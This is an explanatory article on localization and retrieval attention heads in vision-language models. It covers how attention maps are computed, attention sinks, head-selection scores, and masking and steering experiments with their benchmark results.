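# Localization heads in vision-language models, and why a model can look at the right place and still answer wrongly

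## How a vision-language model gets from an image to an answer

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input and replies in text. It can be given a photograph and asked, for example, what is written on a sign or how many people are in a room. To answer well, it has to connect the question to the relevant part of the picture. Researchers call this connection grounding.

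Much of the research on grounding focuses on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one piece of the input to another. A model has hundreds or thousands of them, and a few, known as localization heads, attend to the object in question across many different images. But a model can still answer wrongly when these heads attend to the right place. How to interpret such errors depends on what attention is and what else happens between the image and the answer.

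### From pixels to image tokens

A model is given a photograph in which the word "moma" appears fairly small, and is asked what the word is. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents LLaVA-1.5, an open model built from three parts that most such models share: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The photograph goes through them in that order.

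The vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. For each patch it computes a vector, a list of numbers that describes what is there. The encoder also combines information across patches, so the vector for the patch with the first "m" can also reflect its surroundings. The projector, a small two-layer network, then converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for words. The converted vectors are called image tokens. *Imp* (2024), a paper on smaller models of the same design, reports 576 of them per picture. The language model receives the image tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question, each of which stands for a word or part of a word.

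Shrinking an image to fit the fixed grid can lose small details. A photograph 1,000 pixels wide shrinks to a third of its width, so a word 40 pixels wide becomes about 13 pixels wide, narrower than a single patch. The language model then has to get all its information about the four letters of "moma" from one or two vectors.

In newer models, larger images produce more tokens. According to the benchmark paper *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL produces one token for every 32 by 32 pixels because its projector merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a second route for visual detail, in which features from several layers of the vision encoder enter several layers of the language model directly.

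The connector in BLIP-2, an older model, instead condenses the picture into a fixed number of tokens. Each token can draw on every patch, so it has no single place in the picture. To draw an attention map for such a model, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, multiply the attention that the answer position gives each image token by the attention that this token gives each patch.

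### What an attention head copies, and from where

The language model is a stack of layers. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 attention heads in each, or 1,024 heads in all. Each token has a vector that passes up through the stack. In each layer, the heads add to this vector, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, adds to it again. After the last layer, the model turns the vector of the prompt's last token into a probability for each possible next token. It picks one as the start of the answer, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process.

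Only attention heads move information between tokens. Any image information that affects the answer therefore passes through them, either directly from the image tokens to the end of the prompt or through other tokens, such as the words of the question.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, write what one head adds to token $i$ in a form that comes to this:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,x_jW_{OV},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

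Here $x_j$ is the running vector of token $j$, and the matrices $W$ hold numbers learned in training. The right-hand formula gives the attention weights. The head computes a query $x_iW_Q$ for the token that receives information and a key $x_jW_K$ for each token up to and including it. The better a query and a key match, the higher the score. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The left-hand formula describes the copying. The matrix $W_{OV}$, which combines the head's value and output matrices, transforms each token's vector, and the head adds up the results in proportion to their weights.

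Queries and keys determine where a head looks, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these two parts are fully separable. One can record a head's attention weights in one run of the model, hold them fixed in a second run, and study what the head copies separately from where it looks. The paper analyzed toy models of at most two layers, but the algebra is the same for any head of this form.

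An attention map shows only the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for the image tokens, laid out as a grid over the picture. It leaves out the length of the vector that the head extracts from each token, so a bright patch can contribute less to the output than a dim one. Suppose a head gives a patch of sky a weight of 0.6 and extracts a vector of length 0.1 from it, and gives the word "moma" a weight of 0.05 and extracts a vector of length 4. The sky is twelve times as bright as the word on the map, but it contributes 0.06 to the output and the word contributes 0.20.

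By the middle layers, an image token's vector no longer describes only its own patch, because earlier layers can add information from other tokens. A bright patch on the attention map therefore means that the head draws on the vector at that position, but not necessarily on information from those pixels.

A map also depends on the reading position, the token $i$ from which attention is measured, so two maps of the same head on the same picture can differ only because studies chose different tokens. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, use the last token of the text, reasoning that it has gathered information from the whole sentence. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues use the token that starts the answer. Others average over all the words of the question.

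### Attention sinks and the trouble with averages

Since the weights must sum to one, a head that finds no good match must still place its attention somewhere. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) traces attention sinks in transformers to this constraint. Attention sinks are a few tokens that draw a large share of the attention regardless of what the input is about. In language models, the sink is usually the first token.

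Image tokens can be sinks too. Kang and colleagues found in *See What You Are Told* that in LLaVA-1.5 the same few patches receive high attention whether the text token is "knife" or "cup", and that most of these patches lie in the background. Their vectors have extreme values in the same few coordinates as the vector of the start-of-text token. The model's performance hardly changed when the researchers stopped the text from attending to these patches, but it dropped sharply when they blocked the same number of random image tokens.

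These sinks seem to come more from the language model than from the vision encoder. Vision encoders also produce some tokens with unusually large vectors, but *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that language models make little use of them. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with the same vision encoder but different language models. Sinks received 2 percent of the attention within the image in one model and 24 percent in the other.

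The same paper gives the most specific account so far of what makes an image token a sink. The token's key points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key, so it attracts queries regardless of their content. When the researchers gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those eight received more than 90 percent of the attention within the image. Natural sinks contribute little to the heads' output because their value vectors are small. In the four models where the researchers tested this, sinks held 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied 3 to 16 percent of the heads' output.

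Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens that excludes the text sink, and some image tokens act as sinks instead. These tokens carry values of ordinary size, and removing them changes the model's output, so deleting a sink is not always harmless.

An average over all heads usually makes a poor map, partly because of sinks and partly because it dilutes the few heads that track an object. Suppose every head gives the image the same total attention, but only 3 heads out of 1,024 put all of theirs on an object and the rest put none there. The object's share of the average is then 0.3 percent. If it covers 10 of the 576 patches, evenly spread attention would have given it 1.7 percent, so the average makes the object look less relevant than the rest of the image. Averaging also mixes layers that behave differently. In the maps in *SAGE* (2026), the early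 and final layers highlight nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, and only the middle layers change with it. A raw average mostly shows what heads do when they are not tracking anything, though averages can still be useful after a correction for sinks.

### Four places where an answer can fail

A wrong answer can start at any of four points along this path.

The model may fail to locate the evidence. In the formula, this means that no head gives much attention weight to the evidence region, the part of the image that contains the information needed to answer.

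Another possible cause is a resolution failure, in which the heads put their weight on the correct image tokens, but the encoder has compressed the detail so far that the tokens' vectors hold too little information to determine the answer. More attention to those tokens would not help. The "moma" picture is a likely case. When Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues gave it to BLIP-2, the model answered "ama", which suggests that it had located the word but could not make out all the letters. When the researchers zoomed in on the word without changing the question, the model gradually arrived at the right answer. They describe a similar case with a bird, which BLIP-2 first called "white" and then, as the crop tightened, an egret.

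In a selection failure, the image tokens contain the detail, but it is lost when a head combines them. The head adds up contributions from hundreds of tokens, and those from the evidence region may be a small part of the total. If a question concerns one cup on a crowded table, the vectors for that cup may represent it clearly, but contributions from the other cups, plates and hands can still outweigh theirs.

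The last step is readout. It can fail when the evidence reaches the later layers but the answer follows something else, such as what the model has learned to expect. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of familiar things with one feature altered, such as birds with three legs and dogs with five, and asked models to count. They also drew attention maps for one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It attends to the legs of an altered animal but still gives the usual number. When shown an Audi logo with a fifth ring, it attends to all five rings and answers "4".

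The animal example is only suggestive. The maps are illustrations, with no count of how often the pattern occurs, and those for the wrong answers come from the final layer, where *SAGE* found attention to be much the same for every prompt. The legs might draw attention there even if the question were about the animal's color. The maps also show only attention weights, so they do not reveal whether the extra leg was missing from the vectors, outweighed by other tokens, or present in the later layers but overridden.

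Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues ask whether models struggle with small objects because the objects are hard to locate or because their details are hard to perceive. If those are the only two explanations, evidence that a model located the object but answered wrongly is also evidence that it could not make out the details. But the error could also come from selection or readout. Evidence that the model located the object then rules out only one of four explanations, and telling the other three apart takes experiments that change the picture, the tokens or the model's internal vectors.

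Such experiments need questions with known answers, and preferably a known evidence region. The questions often come from four benchmarks. In RefCOCO, the model must mark the one object in a picture that a phrase describes. TextVQA has questions about text in the picture, like the word "moma". V* has questions about small targets in large images and includes a box around each target. POPE tests whether models report objects that are not there, using questions about whether a named object is present.

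## Finding the heads by attention mass and spatial entropy

The name "localization head" comes from *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, which Kang and colleagues presented at CVPR 2025. They wanted to find the object that a phrase such as "the blue mug" describes, using only the attention of existing models without further training. They chose heads by scoring each one on how much of its attention goes to the image and how compact its attention map is.

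Neither score uses the object's true location, so choosing the heads requires images and phrases but no annotated boxes. However, a head can score well on both without tracking the object.

### How much attention the image gets

Kang and colleagues give the model a RefCOCO image and a phrase describing one object in it, then read each head's attention from the last text token, which is the full stop in "the pizza mouth." They leave out the first two layers because earlier research had found that they work differently from the rest. This leaves 960 of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

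For each head, they add up the weights on the image tokens:

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{576}\alpha_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight from the last text token to image token $i$, so $S$ is the fraction of the head's attention that goes to the image.

The researchers average this attention sum over 1,000 random picture-phrase pairs from the RefCOCO training set and sort the heads from lowest to highest. The sorted scores form a curve that stays low for most heads and rises steeply at the end. They put the cutoff where the curve bends most sharply, which is at 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and between 0.18 and 0.42 in six other models. A head therefore passes if its score is high relative to the other heads in its model.

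A cutoff of 0.24 is low. If a prompt has 40 text tokens and 576 image tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would put 94 percent of it on the image. Most heads put less than 24 percent there, probably because much of their weight goes to the attention sink at the start of the text.

The attention sum only removes heads that pay little attention to the image. A head can still pass if it attends to the mug, spreads its attention over the whole kitchen, or focuses on an attention sink, a background patch that draws attention regardless of its relevance.

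### How compact the map is

An object usually covers patches that lie next to each other, so a head that follows the object should have one bright cluster on its map. Spatial entropy measures how close a map comes to this. For a 24-by-24 map, the calculation has three steps:

1. Take the mean of the 576 weights and mark every patch above it as active.
2. Group the active patches into connected components. Two active patches belong to the same component if they touch along a side or at a corner, so each patch has up to eight neighbors.
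3. Work out what share of the active patches each component holds, and compute the entropy of these shares.

In symbols, with $N$ components and $|C_i|$ patches in component $i$:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(C_i)\ln P(C_i),\qquad P(C_i)=\frac{|C_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}|C_j|}$$

Suppose a map has ten active patches. If they all form one component, its share is 1, and since $\ln 1=0$, the entropy is 0. If nine are together and one is off by itself, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and

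$$H=-(0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.33$$

Five separate pairs have a share of 0.2 each, which gives $H=\ln 5\approx 1.61$. Ten isolated patches give $\ln 10\approx 2.30$.

Changing the base of the logarithm would scale all these values by the same factor, so the ranking of the heads would not change. The paper's appendix gives $H$ a range from 0 to 1, but three equal components give $H=\ln 3\approx 1.10$.

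The calculation follows *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers* (2022), which uses spatial entropy as a training objective for image networks. Ordinary entropy ignores which patches are neighbors. If ten patches share all the attention equally, their ordinary entropy is $\ln 10$ whether they form a cluster or are scattered across the image. Ordinary entropy also rises with the size of the object, while the spatial entropy of a single cluster is 0 at any size.

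Marking patches as active or inactive discards most of the information about brightness. The threshold is also relative, because it is the mean of the head's own map. A head that gives the picture only 1 percent of its attention can still have an entropy of 0 if that 1 percent falls on one cluster, which is one reason to check the attention sum first.

Spatial entropy also doesn't measure where the object is. A tight patch of attention scores 0 whether it falls on the mug or in an empty corner, and so does a single cluster that covers half the picture. Even a checkerboard scores 0, because its active squares touch at the corners and count as one cluster.

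Image sinks can score 0 as well. Suppose a head gives half of its image attention to one sink patch in the background and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 575 patches. Each of those patches then gets about half the mean weight, so the sink is the only active patch and the map counts as perfectly compact.

### Counting how often a head is compact

To deal with clusters in the wrong place, Kang and colleagues use 1,000 picture-phrase pairs. For each pair, they list the ten heads with the lowest spatial entropy among those that passed the attention cutoff. A head's selection frequency is the percentage of pairs for which it makes this list. They repeat the count five times and average the results.

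A head's attention may form a tight cluster by chance on one picture, but it is unlikely to do so on hundreds. Since the phrases refer to different objects in different places, a head whose attention is repeatedly compact is probably attending to the object the phrase refers to. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 in layer 14 has the highest selection frequency, followed by head 13 in the same layer. The three heads the researchers use in LLaVA-1.5-13B are in layers 7, 15 and 16.

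In the models where the researchers varied the settings, the same three heads ranked highest with different attention cutoffs and with lists of 1 to 14 heads instead of ten.

But a head could also be compact every time by attending to the same spot in every picture. Such a head would have a very high selection frequency while ignoring the phrase completely. Counting over many samples therefore cannot by itself ensure that the heads follow the text, although Kang and colleagues argue that it does, because the count doesn't involve comparing a map with the object.

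The researchers make that comparison in a separate test. They mark the above-mean patches of each head's map and measure how well these match the object's true outline, using intersection over union. This is the area the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if they do not overlap. The researchers average it over 1,000 pairs for each head and check whether heads that are selected more often also have a higher overlap.

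The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is above 0.7 in every model, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. In the six models that the appendix adds, it is between 0.72 and 0.79. This correlation is better evidence than the selection frequency that the top heads follow the object, because the heads were chosen without using the annotated outlines.

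The test includes only heads with a selection frequency of at least 1 percent, so it could leave out a head that reliably marks an object's outer edges in several separate pieces, even though that head also locates the object. A head that always attended to the middle of the picture would get some overlap without locating the object, because people tend to photograph things in the middle.

A stricter test would keep the picture and change the phrase to one that describes another object. RefCOCO allows this, since it has about seven phrases per picture. If a head follows the phrase, its attention should move to the new object, whereas the attention of a head that tends to attend to the same area whatever the phrase should stay there.

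### From three heads to a box

Kang and colleagues then use the heads to draw a box around the object in a new picture. They take the attention maps of the three heads with the highest selection frequency, smooth each map slightly to reduce noise, and add them together. They mark the patches where the sum is above its mean, outline each cluster of marked patches, and keep only the largest outline. The box is the smallest rectangle that contains this outline. When a task requires the object's exact shape, they pass the box to Segment Anything, a separate model that traces objects.

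The score on RefCOCO is the percentage of predicted boxes whose intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. A box of the right size still counts as correct if it is off to one side by a third of its width, which gives an intersection over union of exactly 0.5.

The table compares the three-head method with several others on RefCOCO and RefCOCOg, a similar benchmark with longer phrases. All numbers are from the validation sets. The four models marked "yes" were trained on the benchmarks' training data.

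| Method | Trained to locate objects on these benchmarks | RefCOCO | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundVLP | no | 65.0 | 74.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three heads | no | 86.5 | 82.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads | no | 87.2 | 84.3 |
| Shikra-7B | yes | 87.0 | 82.3 |
| Shikra-13B | yes | 87.8 | 82.6 |
| Ferret-13B | yes | 89.5 | 85.8 |
| CogVLM-17B | yes | 92.8 | 89.8 |

With three heads, LLaVA-1.5 comes close to Shikra and Ferret, which start from the same base language models but are trained for grounding. It does far better than GroundVLP, the best earlier method without such training. The strongest trained models still score about five points higher than LLaVA-1.5.

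The heads can also locate objects that are described indirectly. ReasonSeg is a benchmark of phrases that require some inference, like "the container used for drinking, located next to the plate". On its validation set, LLaVA-1.5-13B with three heads scored 60.5, and LISA-13B, a model trained to mark objects, scored 60.3. On the larger test set, LISA scored slightly higher, 50.8 to 49.9.

These scores depend only on the largest cluster, so a map can have other bright areas and still produce a correct box. They do not measure the evidence share, which is the fraction of a head's image attention that falls on the object.

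The same models rarely gave a correct box when asked to write it as text. On RefCOCOg, LLaVA-1.5-13B gave a correct box 5.3 percent of the time, while its three heads located the object 84.3 percent of the time. The figures were 2.9 and 82.3 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 1.5 and 65.2 percent for DeepSeek-VL-1.3B.

The gap between where a model attends and what it replies is very large here, but writing coordinates is an unusual task. A model may be able to tell which mug is blue and describe it without being able to convert its position into four numbers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the scores are low because the models focus on describing objects, and that the heads may support ordinary text generation only indirectly. The result doesn't measure how often a model attends to the right object and then answers an ordinary question wrongly.

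The paper calls localization heads an innate property of vision-language models. "Innate" can only mean that the heads exist before anyone adapts the models to this task. The appendix suggests that the models may have learned to locate objects from box coordinates in their earlier training data.

Three heads do not capture all the location information in attention, at least in small models. Kang and colleagues compare their method with F-LMM, which leaves the vision-language model unchanged but trains an extra network to turn the attention of all its heads into an outline. On RefCOCO outlines, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B scored 56.3 with three heads and 75.0 with F-LMM, while LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 74.2 and 75.2. The smaller model's attention may contain much of the same information, but spread over more heads or in a form that needs more processing.

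The researchers also varied the number of heads and scored the resulting outlines on RefCOCO. Averaged over ten models, the score was 64.5 with the best head alone, 66.0 with two heads and 67.1 with three, so the second and third heads together added only 2.6 points. The score was 66.6 with four heads (the paper's table prints 65.4, which does not match its rows) and fell to 58.9 with five.

Kang and colleagues attribute the decline to noise or redundancy in the added heads. Redundancy alone would not lower the score, because a fifth map that matched the others would leave the box roughly unchanged. The fifth head probably highlights something other than the object often enough to shift or enlarge the box. The ranking seems to become unreliable after only a few heads, even though its correlation with overlap is high across the whole list.

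### Why both scores are needed

In another experiment, on LLaVA-1.5-13B, the researchers chose heads by attention sum alone, by spatial entropy alone, or by both. In each case, they either used the three most frequently selected heads for every picture or chose the three best-scoring heads for each picture separately. The table shows the percentage of correct boxes on RefCOCO.

| Heads chosen by | Chosen anew for each picture | Same three for every picture |
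|---|---|---|
| Attention sum only | 23.7 | 23.9 |
| Spatial entropy only | 29.8 | 31.3 |
| Both | 67.4 | 87.2 |

Using both scores makes the largest difference, because a head with a high attention sum may not single out an object, and one with low entropy may hardly attend to the picture.

Using the same heads for every picture adds almost 20 points when the method uses both scores. When it chooses heads separately for each picture, it sometimes picks one whose attention happens to cluster tightly in the wrong place, an error that fixed heads often avoid.

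When heads are chosen by spatial entropy alone, however, using the same three for every image adds only 1.5 points. Their attention is consistently among the most compact, but their boxes are wrong more than two-thirds of the time. So a head's attention can be reliably compact without focusing on the object the phrase describes, and selection frequency works only after the attention sum has removed many such heads.

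It may not remove all of them. *Gaze Heads* (Gandikota and Bau, 2026) adapts the method to a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and describes an additional filter in the code that Kang and colleagues released. This filter drops heads whose attention concentrates on the bottom row of the picture, but Kang and colleagues' paper doesn't mention it. The filter would make sense if some heads in LLaVA attend to the bottom row whatever the phrase is, since these could pass both scores. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper alone could end up with different heads.

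Gandikota and Bau selected heads whose attention moves when the question changes. They showed the model six-panel comic strips, asked about one panel at a time, and looked for heads that attended to the panel in question. Only one of their top ten heads was also in the top ten by spatial entropy. The two top-100 lists shared 26 heads, compared with about 9 expected by chance.

The comparison may understate the agreement. For the entropy ranking, Gandikota and Bau averaged each head's map over the questions about all six panels, whereas Kang and colleagues computed the entropy separately for each picture. If a head's attention moves from panel to panel, its averaged map looks spread out even if its attention is compact each time.

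*GRIT* (2026) starts with the 50 heads that attend most to the image and, instead of ranking them by compactness, keeps the five whose maps change most from one generated token to the next. A head that mostly attends to the same spot would rank low, however compact its map.

### The third banana from the right

Even the best heads sometimes fail to single out the right object. In one RefCOCO picture, the phrase "third from right" refers to a banana in a row of bananas. LLaVA-1.5-13B's box is wrong, and head 39 in layer 15, one of its three localization heads, attends to both the third and the fourth banana from the right.

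This is a failure to locate the evidence. The head attends to the bananas but does not concentrate on one of them, so the error is already visible in the attention weights. With the altered Audi logo, the attention was in the right place. A sharper image of the third banana would not obviously help, because the difficulty is deciding which banana the phrase refers to.

Spatial entropy might not reveal the error either. If the two bananas touch on the grid of patches, they form one component and the map's entropy is 0. If they are separate and equally large, the entropy is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, but a phrase that correctly refers to two such objects would give the same value.

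Kang and colleagues discuss only this one failure in detail. LLaVA-1.5-13B's boxes are wrong for about 13 percent of the phrases in the RefCOCO validation set, and the paper does not break these errors down. Some may be similar to the banana failure. In others, the heads may have attended to the right object, but the smoothing, the threshold or the choice of the largest cluster produced a poor box.

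Attention mass and spatial entropy don't show whether the model uses these heads, and Kang and colleagues never mask a head to see what the model does without it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* that the analysis "stops at attention shape". Later studies mask heads to test whether the model needs them, and some choose heads by how much attention falls inside an annotated box.

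The task is also easier in one respect than answering a question, because it requires only a correct box. A model asked "What is written on the sign?" can find the sign and still fail at resolution, selection or readout. The paper does not check whether the models answer such questions correctly when their localization heads attend to the right place.

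## Other ways to choose the heads, and whether the model needs them

Kang and colleagues chose their localization heads without using object locations. When a dataset has a box around each object, researchers can instead rank heads by how much attention each one places inside the box.

A high rank only describes where a head attends. To find out whether the model relies on a head, researchers either mask it and see whether the answers get worse, or steer its attention toward a chosen region and see whether the answer changes to match. Recent studies disagree about which heads pass these tests, and random heads can do surprisingly well on the steering test.

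### Scoring heads against the true box

Park and colleagues showed that most earlier scores fit one formula. For one head and one sample $s$, which consists of a picture, a phrase and a box, the score is

$$\text{score}(s)=\frac{1}{|Q_s|}\sum_{t\in Q_s}\Phi_{j\in K_s}\left[\alpha_{tj}\right]$$

Here $Q_s$ is the set of reading positions, $K_s$ is the set of image tokens that overlap the box, and $\alpha_{tj}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to image token $j$. The function $\Phi$ turns the weights on the box into a single number. A final step combines the scores from all samples.

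Anyone who uses the formula has to make three choices:

- **Reading position:** the words of the prompt, or the tokens of the answer as the model writes it.
- **Aggregation over image tokens:** the sum of the weights inside the box, or a yes-or-no score that is 1 only if the head's most-attended token lies inside it.
- **Aggregation over samples:** the average score, or a count of how often the head ranks near the top, as in Kang and colleagues' method.

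Suppose a blue mug covers ten image tokens. A head gives each of them a weight of 0.02 and gives one background patch 0.10. The weights on the mug's tokens sum to 0.20, but the yes-or-no score is 0 because the background patch has the highest single weight.

The sum also has a weakness, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over the picture still puts 40 percent of it in a box that covers 40 percent of the picture. All heads are scored on the same boxes, so this doesn't directly favor any one head, but it raises the scores of heads that attend heavily to the picture as a whole.

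The gaze score, with which Gandikota and Bau chose their heads on six-panel comic strips, is another case of the formula. They read the attention from the last prompt token:

$$\text{gaze score}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}A_{k,k}$$

$A_{k,k}$ is the attention that the head gives panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. A head that always puts 0.6 of its attention on panel 3 scores 0.1, because only one question in six is about panel 3. A head that puts 0.3 on whichever panel the question names scores 0.3. The score therefore penalizes heads that attend to the same place regardless of the question, which spatial entropy cannot do.

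### Masking twenty heads in eleven models

Park and colleagues compared the ways of choosing heads by masking the heads each one selected, which means setting those heads' entire output to zero. They ranked the heads on 200 RefCOCO samples, masked the top 20, and had the model write the object's box as text for the other 8,611 samples.

The choice of which tokens to read attention from mattered most. The most reliable version read attention from the answer tokens, summed it over the box and averaged over samples. The researchers call the heads this version ranks highest "visual retrieval heads".

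The table shows the percentage of correct boxes on RefCOCO for six of the eleven models they tested.

| Model | No masking | 20 random heads masked | 20 visual retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 85.8 | 77.8 | 5.0 |
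| Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision | 74.2 | 73.8 | 18.0 |

Across all eleven models, masking the visual retrieval heads lowered scores by 56 to 85 percentage points, while masking random heads never lowered them by more than 8. The masked models nearly always wrote a well-formed box but put it in the wrong place, so the drop was not due to a general failure to produce text.

The same heads matter for answering ordinary questions as well as for writing coordinates. In four models, masking them lowered accuracy by 9 to 41 points on seven benchmarks about attributes, spatial relations, counting and visual mathematics. Masking random heads lowered it by at most 5 points.

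No single head is essential. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was still 85.1 percent without the top head and 79.3 percent without the top five, but it fell to 9.7 percent without the top ten. The remaining heads can apparently make up for the loss of a few, so a study that masked one head at a time would have found almost no effect.

The heads also seem to come from the language model more than from the training on images. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B have different vision encoders but related language models. When the researchers took the top-ranked heads in LLaVA-NeXT and masked the heads at the same positions in Magma, Magma's accuracy dropped from 68.8 percent to zero. Masking Magma's own top-ranked heads reduced it to 7.8 percent.

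Park and colleagues ran the same test in four models on heads chosen by Kang and colleagues' method. In all four, masking those heads did less damage than masking the visual retrieval heads.

The comparison gives the visual retrieval heads two advantages. The researchers ranked them using the true boxes, and they did so while the model performed the same task they later tested it on. Kang and colleagues' method has neither advantage. Still, the result supports the idea that a head can produce a good map of the object even if the model barely needs that head to report the object's location. Attention maps alone could not show how much the model needs a head.

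### The choice of score changes which heads turn up

The scores in these comparisons differ in several ways. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) separated these differences in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* by building 12 scores for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They combined two types of question, three reading positions and two sets of pictures.

An ordinal question asks about a position, such as "What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?" A referring question names an object, such as "Find the truck." The reading position is either the last prompt token, the words of the question, or the tokens of the answer. The pictures are strips of six comic panels or six photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Each combination of question type, reading position and picture type gives a ranking of the model's 1,152 heads, and the researchers keep the top 100.

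They first checked how stable a ranking is when only the sample changes. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. The overlap fell to a median of 84 heads when the pictures changed from comics to photographs, 55 when the question type changed, and 49 when the reading position changed.

Switching between comics and photographs had the least effect on which heads were selected, even though the two look very different. The effect of changing the question type depended on where the researchers read attention. About 36 heads stayed selected when they read it at the last prompt token, compared with 73 to 79 when they read it at the question's words.

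The gaze score and a version of the retrieval score computed from attention at the question's words shared only two of their top 20 heads. In seven other models, their top-100 lists shared between 25 and 86 heads. Two papers can therefore report largely different sets of heads as the ones that track objects in the same model.

### Necessity and steering scores for the same heads

Kadir and Sonntag next tested whether the model needs each of the 12 sets and whether each set can control the answer.

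For the necessity score, they show the model a photograph and ask "Which of the following is shown in this image?" with four lettered options. They stop the 100 heads from attending to image tokens, but leave their attention to text alone, and record how far the probability of the correct letter falls. They repeat this with an unrelated photograph that shows none of the options:

$$\text{necessity}=\Delta P_{\text{matching photo}}-\Delta P_{\text{unrelated photo}}$$

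The subtraction is meant to remove effects of masking that don't depend on the picture's content. The average change for unrelated photographs was close to zero, so the score nearly equals the drop for matching photographs.

For the steering score, they show a grid of four photographs. They force the heads to attend to the photograph that matches the correct option $c$, then to one that matches a wrong option, and compare the probability of the correct letter:

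$$\text{steering}=P(c\mid\text{heads on the correct photo})-P(c\mid\text{heads on a wrong photo})$$

A score of 1 would mean that the heads fully control the answer, and a score of 0 would mean that where they attend has no effect on it. The table gives both scores, with results for heads found on comics before the slash and results for heads found on COCO photographs after it.

| Question type | Reading position | Necessity | Steering |
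|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Last prompt token | −0.009 / −0.002 | −0.003 / 0.159 |
| Ordinal | Words of the question | 0.043 / 0.036 | 0.139 / 0.169 |
| Ordinal | Answer tokens | 0.017 / 0.038 | 0.033 / 0.073 |
| Referring | Last prompt token | 0.002 / −0.002 | −0.303 / −0.132 |
| Referring | Words of the question | 0.116 / 0.126 | 0.173 / 0.148 |
| Referring | Answer tokens | 0.030 / 0.010 | 0.078 / 0.102 |

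Two of the 12 sets tested had the strongest evidence of necessity. Both were found with referring questions and read at the words of the question. The researchers compared each with 250 random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer. The random sets scored close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.007, and the two discovered sets scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above them. Only these two sets had effects that remained significant after correction for testing 12 sets. The other ten could not have passed that correction, however large their effects, because each was compared with only 20 random sets.

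General damage doesn't explain the result. Masking 400 random heads gave a score of only 0.025, and masking every head in three neighboring layers gave −0.001. Heavy attention to the image doesn't explain it either, since the 100 heads that attend most to image tokens scored −0.002.

The effect is statistically very clear but not large. Masking the most necessary set of heads lowered the model's probability for the correct letter from 0.995 to 0.883.

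The question may be too easy, because a photograph with one main object requires no search and the model can pick up the object through many other heads. Kadir and Sonntag therefore built a second test with grids of four photographs, only one of which matches an option. They hid one cell at a time from the heads and compared the effect of hiding the relevant cell with that of hiding another. The largest possible score is 0.716, which they got by graying out the relevant photograph itself.

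On this test, the two sets from referring questions and question words scored 0.381 and 0.333, about half of the maximum. The other sets read at question words or answer tokens scored 0.18 to 0.27, and the four sets read at the last prompt token scored at most 0.007. So when the model has to find the relevant photograph, much of its information about that photograph comes through these 100 heads.

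The pattern mostly holds in five other models, including three from outside the Qwen family. In all five, masking heads chosen by their attention at question words or answer tokens did more damage than masking one random set of heads. Masking heads chosen at the last prompt token had little effect in four of these models, but in Qwen3.5-9B it did as much damage as masking the others, with a score of 0.223.

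### Steering works with random heads too

The best-known steering result comes from Gandikota and Bau, who tested the 100 heads with the highest gaze scores, which they call gaze heads. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in a six-panel strip without naming a panel, and forced the gaze heads to attend to one of the six. Another model then judged which panel the answer described. The answer matched the chosen panel 83.1 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent by chance. When they steered 100 random heads from a similar range of layers instead, the figure was 14.6 percent.

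The same intervention on heads chosen by Kang and colleagues' method reached 60.2 percent. On ordinary photographs, the model named an object 76.5 percent of the time when the researchers steered gaze heads to its box, compared with 25.9 percent when they steered random heads.

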